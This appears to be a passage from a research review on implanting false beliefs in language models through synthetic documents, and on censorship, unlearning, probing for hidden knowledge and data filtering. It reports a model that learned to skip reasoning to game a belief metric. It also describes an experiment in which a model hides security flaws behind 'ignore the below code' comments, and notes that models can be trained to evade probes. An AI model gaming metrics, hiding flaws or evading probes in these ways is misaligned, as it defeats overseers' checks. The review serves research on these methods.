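belief rate = u × (1 − c),

where u is the share of answers that use the claim and c is the share of those answers that cite the prompt. If a model uses the claim in 90% of its answers and cites the prompt in a third of those, its belief rate is 60%. Training it never to mention the prompt raises this to 90%, even if it regards the claim exactly as before. The researchers tested the model on different kinds of question from those in the RL, but a habit of not mentioning the prompt could easily carry over to them. In one early run, the model learned to write almost no reasoning at all and scored a perfect belief rate of 1.0.

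They therefore looked for evidence that the reward hadn't directly affected. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal values into the words they point towards, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among the top ten. Just after a false claim in the marked field, the original model averaged 0.53 such words, compared with 0.01 after a true one. The model trained on documents, before any RL, averaged 0.01 after both.

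This is consistent with the model believing the claims, but the training might also have suppressed signs of doubt. When the researchers put false statements in the system prompt outside the marked field, the original model averaged 1.74 such words and the trained models only about 0.3. The training had made the models less likely to register falsehoods anywhere in a prompt. After RL, but not before, the model tended to give up claims under pressure if they had more signs of doubt, so the lens does seem to measure something relevant.

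### Belief or a consistent role?

A model could pass many of these tests by playing a character who bakes cakes at 450°F, but it should then drop the role when given a good reason. Slocum and colleagues tested this by telling the original Llama to pretend that a claim was true. It answered ordinary questions much like an SDF model but did poorly on tests that told it to examine its beliefs. When a mistake would cause real harm, it also gave the false answer much less often than SDF models did, at least for subtle claims and events before the cutoff. SDF therefore produces more than the pretending that a prompt can produce.

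In another experiment, researchers put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The model still adopted the claims, except the egregious ones. But when they trained it on conversations whose system prompt told it to pretend that the claim was true, it didn't believe the claim once that prompt was removed. They suggest that this training changed only how the model played a role, not its ordinary answers. This fits the picture of a model as a mixture of characters.

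A role that the model never drops would be hard to tell from a belief. The two could still differ in whether the model can recover the old fact. Wang and colleagues suggest a stricter test, which is to see whether a model can be trained to distinguish its implanted beliefs from true ones. The adversarial probe is a milder version of this test, and it failed only on the more plausible claims.

Other results don't fit neatly into either category. Wang and colleagues told a model to hide security flaws in code, and implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip code marked with a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model sometimes added such comments to its code, but when shown descriptions of both possibilities, it almost always recognised the claim as false. The model that solved problems with the inverse cube law also used a claim that it rejected on reflection.

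*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that researchers can easily check. That seems right for egregious claims, where whether the model appears to believe the claim depends on the test. For plausible claims, the tendencies mostly agree, so it seems reasonable to call the result a belief. A prompt alone produces a much less stable version, because the model uses the claim but can still revert to its contrary knowledge.

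### What SDF costs

Training on synthetic documents can also affect a model's answers to questions that aren't about the chosen belief. One model trained without the tag and the web pages brought up a drug from its documents when asked for advice about a career in healthcare policy. Including the tag and the web pages greatly reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. It also makes the model less likely to use the claim when a developer wants it to, so Højmark and Scheurer left out the tag, and sometimes the web pages as well.

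SDF can also damage the model's ability to hold a conversation, because the documents aren't written as chats. One large model that Højmark and Scheurer trained continued past the end of its answer into random text 2–10% of the time, while another almost never did. Their models also did worse on tests of general knowledge and following instructions. Wang and colleagues found little loss of general ability in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B. They found a large loss in GPT-4o mini, probably because OpenAI's training service required them to present the documents as chat replies.

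*What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that SDF changed related beliefs in the expected direction in a model with three billion weights, but also changed unrelated beliefs that should have stayed the same. A model with eight billion weights kept its unrelated beliefs more reliably but didn't always update the related ones strongly.

The clearest measurement of a side effect comes from Sutradhar and Roger. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional, and calculated

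separation = average P(real) for real things − average P(real) for fictional things,

where P(real) is the probability that the model gives to "real" as its answer. A perfect score is 1. The fictional things in the table are names that the researchers made up, such as a mineral called orrenite, so the models had never read about them.

| Qwen3-8B model | P(real), real things | P(real), invented things | Separation |
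|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| SDF on one claim (average of 25 models) | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Trained to believe claims in its prompt | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |

The SDF models were as confident as before that real things exist, and they still classified Hogwarts and Gotham as fictional. But they had become much more likely to accept unfamiliar names as real, probably because they had been trained on thousands of documents that confidently described people, studies and places that don't exist. Using SDF to teach a model one fact, even a true one, may therefore make it more likely to accept unfounded claims about other things, unless the documents avoid invented details.

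Wang and colleagues also point out that if models come to expect developers to change their beliefs, the models may stop believing even true statements from people. They advise caution about using SDF outside research, and recommend that a developer who uses it on a widely deployed model tell the model so and announce the decision publicly.

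## Does silencing a fact remove it?

A developer may want a model to lack a fact, rather than believe a false one, because the fact is dangerous or private, or would spoil a test of forecasting. A prompt can tell the model to act as if it didn't know the fact, further training can make it refuse to answer or deny knowing, and unlearning methods try to remove the fact from the weights. Any of these can produce the same "I don't know", so the answer alone doesn't show which one produced it.

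### Answering as if it were 2018

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested whether a prompt could make a model answer as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, even though the pandemic delayed them to 2021. If this worked, researchers could test a model's forecasts of past events without worrying that it was remembering the outcome.

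The test had 675 questions about facts that later changed, such as who is president of the United States, 303 about words that gained a new meaning, such as "TikTok", and 689 about things that a later event affected only indirectly, such as the date of the Olympics. The prompt succeeded if it made the model change its answer or, for word meanings, give a definition closer to the old one. Across three ordinary models and two prompts, it succeeded about 82.5% of the time for facts that changed directly and 70.0% for word meanings, but only 19.2% for indirect effects. The Olympics question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to infer that the date depends on an event it should ignore.

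The table shows results for one of the prompts. The last two models reason before answering.

| Model | Direct facts | Word meanings | Indirect effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 58% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 75% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84% | 67% | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 90% | 57% | 48% |

Simply asking an ordinary model to reason can make its answers less accurate. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) added "Let's think step by step" to the same prompt, and GPT-4o's share of correct answers on the indirect questions fell from 51% to 25%. They suggest that reasoning led the model to bring up later events. When they had it first restate its cutoff and recall a relevant fact from before that date, the share rose to 66%. These rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. With the original prompt, GPT-4o changed its answer 57% of the time in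 this study and 14% in the earlier one, perhaps partly because Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff.

The researchers also collected 900 historical events that Llama 3.3 could date correctly. For each one, they gave the model a cutoff no later than the event's year and asked whether the event had ever occurred. The model answered no 72% of the time with the original prompt and 90% with the best one. Its weights stayed the same, so it still had the events stored when it denied them. To follow the instruction properly, it even needed the event's date to decide whether to deny it.

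### Refusal and denial

Training can make a model withhold a fact in every conversation. Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their AI services. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of them, while the five non-Chinese models refused at most 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

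That answer could conceal a fact the model learned, or it could be a wrong guess. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have left gaps in the Chinese text that models learn from. Some slanted answers may also reflect what a model learned. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) found that commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English, and linked this to state control of the media.

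Other results point to concealment. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered away from the same questions in Chinese. Gaps in Chinese text don't explain the refusals, though they could make a fact harder to recall in Chinese. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3 models often stated falsehoods about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, but sometimes answered correctly and could identify their own false answers quite accurately. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares Qwen2.5 before and after post-training, and its results are consistent with post-training having introduced the model's sensitivity to Chinese politics. If so, the model could have learned the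 facts in pretraining, before it learned to avoid them.

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 about 646 topics on which China had censored articles, and found that sensitive material often appeared in the model's thinking but not in its final answer. For 72 topics, the thinking used words from the topic's name and the answer used none of them. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because the question had supplied those words. The answers also left out references to government accountability and civic mobilisation that had appeared in the thinking, and these are harder to explain as repetition of the question.

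Recognising a sensitive topic is also different from knowing facts about it. In *How Alignment Routes* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B accurately answered 3% of sensitive questions in Chinese, while GLM-4-9B accurately answered 88%. Probes detected political sensitivity in both models with over 90% accuracy, but they didn't test whether either model knew the answers.

Refusals can also come from outside the model. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), DeepSeek's official app has filters that interrupt or overwrite answers on sensitive topics. These filters change what users see without changing the model.

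### Training a model to forget

Unlearning methods aim to remove information selectively. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) traces them to privacy rules, under which a company might have to delete one person's data from a system it has already trained. Ideally, the result would match a model that had never seen the data. In the notation of *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026), slightly simplified, the goal is

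new weights ≈ A(D without F),

where D is the training data, F is the part to forget and A is the training process. Retraining a large model for every request would cost far too much, so developers instead adjust the existing weights to minimise

L_forget + λ × L_retain.

The first term is low when the model does badly on F, the second is low when it still does well on everything else, and λ sets their relative weight.

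Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, divide the methods into three families:

- Rejection training teaches the model to answer questions about F with "I don't know".
- Gradient ascent runs the usual training in reverse, so that the right answers become less probable.
- Feature randomisation scrambles the values that the model computes internally when it reads text from F.

One study tested nine methods on questions about hazardous biology. After rejection training, the model often answered that it didn't know, but it still scored well on multiple-choice questions about the same material. Gradient ascent badly damaged general knowledge. Models trained this way often chose "I don't know" when it was the fifth option, but they chose "I like the weather in California" about as often when that was the fifth option instead.

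Feature randomisation worked best. It lowered scores on the hazardous material while largely preserving other abilities, but the models then made up answers. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks, one invented a description of the drug. Removing a fact doesn't by itself train a model to say that it doesn't know. With rejection training added, the model declined 63% of the biology questions, but when the researchers asked them again, it declined only 26% both times. Gu and colleagues' own method, which pushes the model's internal values towards those that accompany a refusal, raised the share declined both times to 45%.

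### What a low score can't show

Suppose a test has four options per question, and a model guesses whenever it lacks an answer or withholds one. Its expected score is

k(1 − h) + ¼[1 − k(1 − h)],

where k is the share of answers it knows and h is the share of those that it withholds. A model that knows nothing scores 25%, and so does one that knows 80% of the answers and withholds them all. A score far below 25% would be a sign of knowledge, since a model could hardly avoid the right answer so consistently without recognising it.

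Whether a model appears to have forgotten something can depend on the test. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) examined a model that researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The model seemed to have forgotten a good deal by its creators' measure, but it scored closer to the original model on a trivia test. A model may also be able to deduce a removed fact from others it retains. For example, it may still produce the fact that Ben is Anna's son if it retains the fact that Anna is Ben's mother. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reviews some benchmarks that check for this.

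Suppressed facts often resurface. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) measured this with

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model,

with both accuracies taken after the same attempt to bring the facts back. For facts from pretraining, the rate was above 88%. If the original model scored 70% on a four-option test, a model with nothing left to recover would score 25%, for a rate of about 36%. Most of the information had therefore probably stayed in the weights. But recovery tests can also err in the other direction. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that some tests introduce substantial new information, so a fact that seems to have survived may be one that the test has just taught.

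Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, looked inside the models instead. The method borrows from a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger reaction. For questions that a model answers correctly, Dingeto takes its internal values x at the end of each option and calculates

w = average of (x for the right option − mean x for the wrong options).

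On a new question, the option with the largest x · w is the one the model seems to represent as correct. The table shows how often that option was right in versions of Gemma 2. Circuit breaking is a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material.

| What the training did | Facts the original model knew | Facts it didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Made it answer wrongly unless it sees a trigger | 85% | 30% |
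| Circuit breaking | 90% | about 30% |
| Unlearning by feature randomisation | 39% (85% before) | 35% |

The probe still found the answers that the first two models withheld, but it found almost nothing after unlearning. Unlearning also damaged other knowledge. When Dingeto applied it only to cybersecurity, recognition of biology answers fell from 91% to 68%.

This result and the high recovery rates can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Feature randomisation scrambles the kind of internal values that the probe reads, so the probe would find nothing whether or not the model still encoded the facts. The model may still encode them but be unable to recall them. Dingeto doesn't claim that the model could never relearn them, and reports that a model can be trained to evade the probe.

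### Leaving the facts out of pretraining

A developer can also leave F out of the data from the start, which produces the model that unlearning is meant to imitate. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology text that someone might misuse. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, filtering the data for only some of them.

The filter first searched each document for terms on a list. About 92% of the documents in the main part of pretraining passed without further checks. The strong version of the filter removed all the rest. In a weaker version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final part of training and kept the harmless ones, which cut the share removed there from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

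The researchers tested the models on questions about the filtered subject. Always picking the longest option would get 46% right on the original benchmark, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, where the models judged each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no apparent overall loss in common sense, reading comprehension or knowledge outside biology.

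The effect of filtering also lasted through further training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores on the dangerous material unchanged, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The failure of circuit breaking fits Dingeto's finding that it leaves the answers readable inside the model. The filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much deliberate retraining as models with earlier safeguards. Adding documents full of false biology to implant wrong beliefs brought no clear further benefit.

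These models were small, and even the unfiltered one answered only about half of the original benchmark's questions correctly. A much more capable model might deduce some of the missing facts from the science that remains. Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than for changing behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from pretraining data, the resulting models didn't reliably resist misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, while a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge.

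Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using a fact that someone gives it. The filtered models did well on questions about the dangerous material when a passage containing the answer was in the context, just as Claude Opus 5 could name the winner of the midterms after reading the result. This is a weakness in a model that anyone can download, but a company that runs the model on its own servers could benefit from it by leaving the material out of the weights and supplying it only to users it trusts, such as vaccine researchers.
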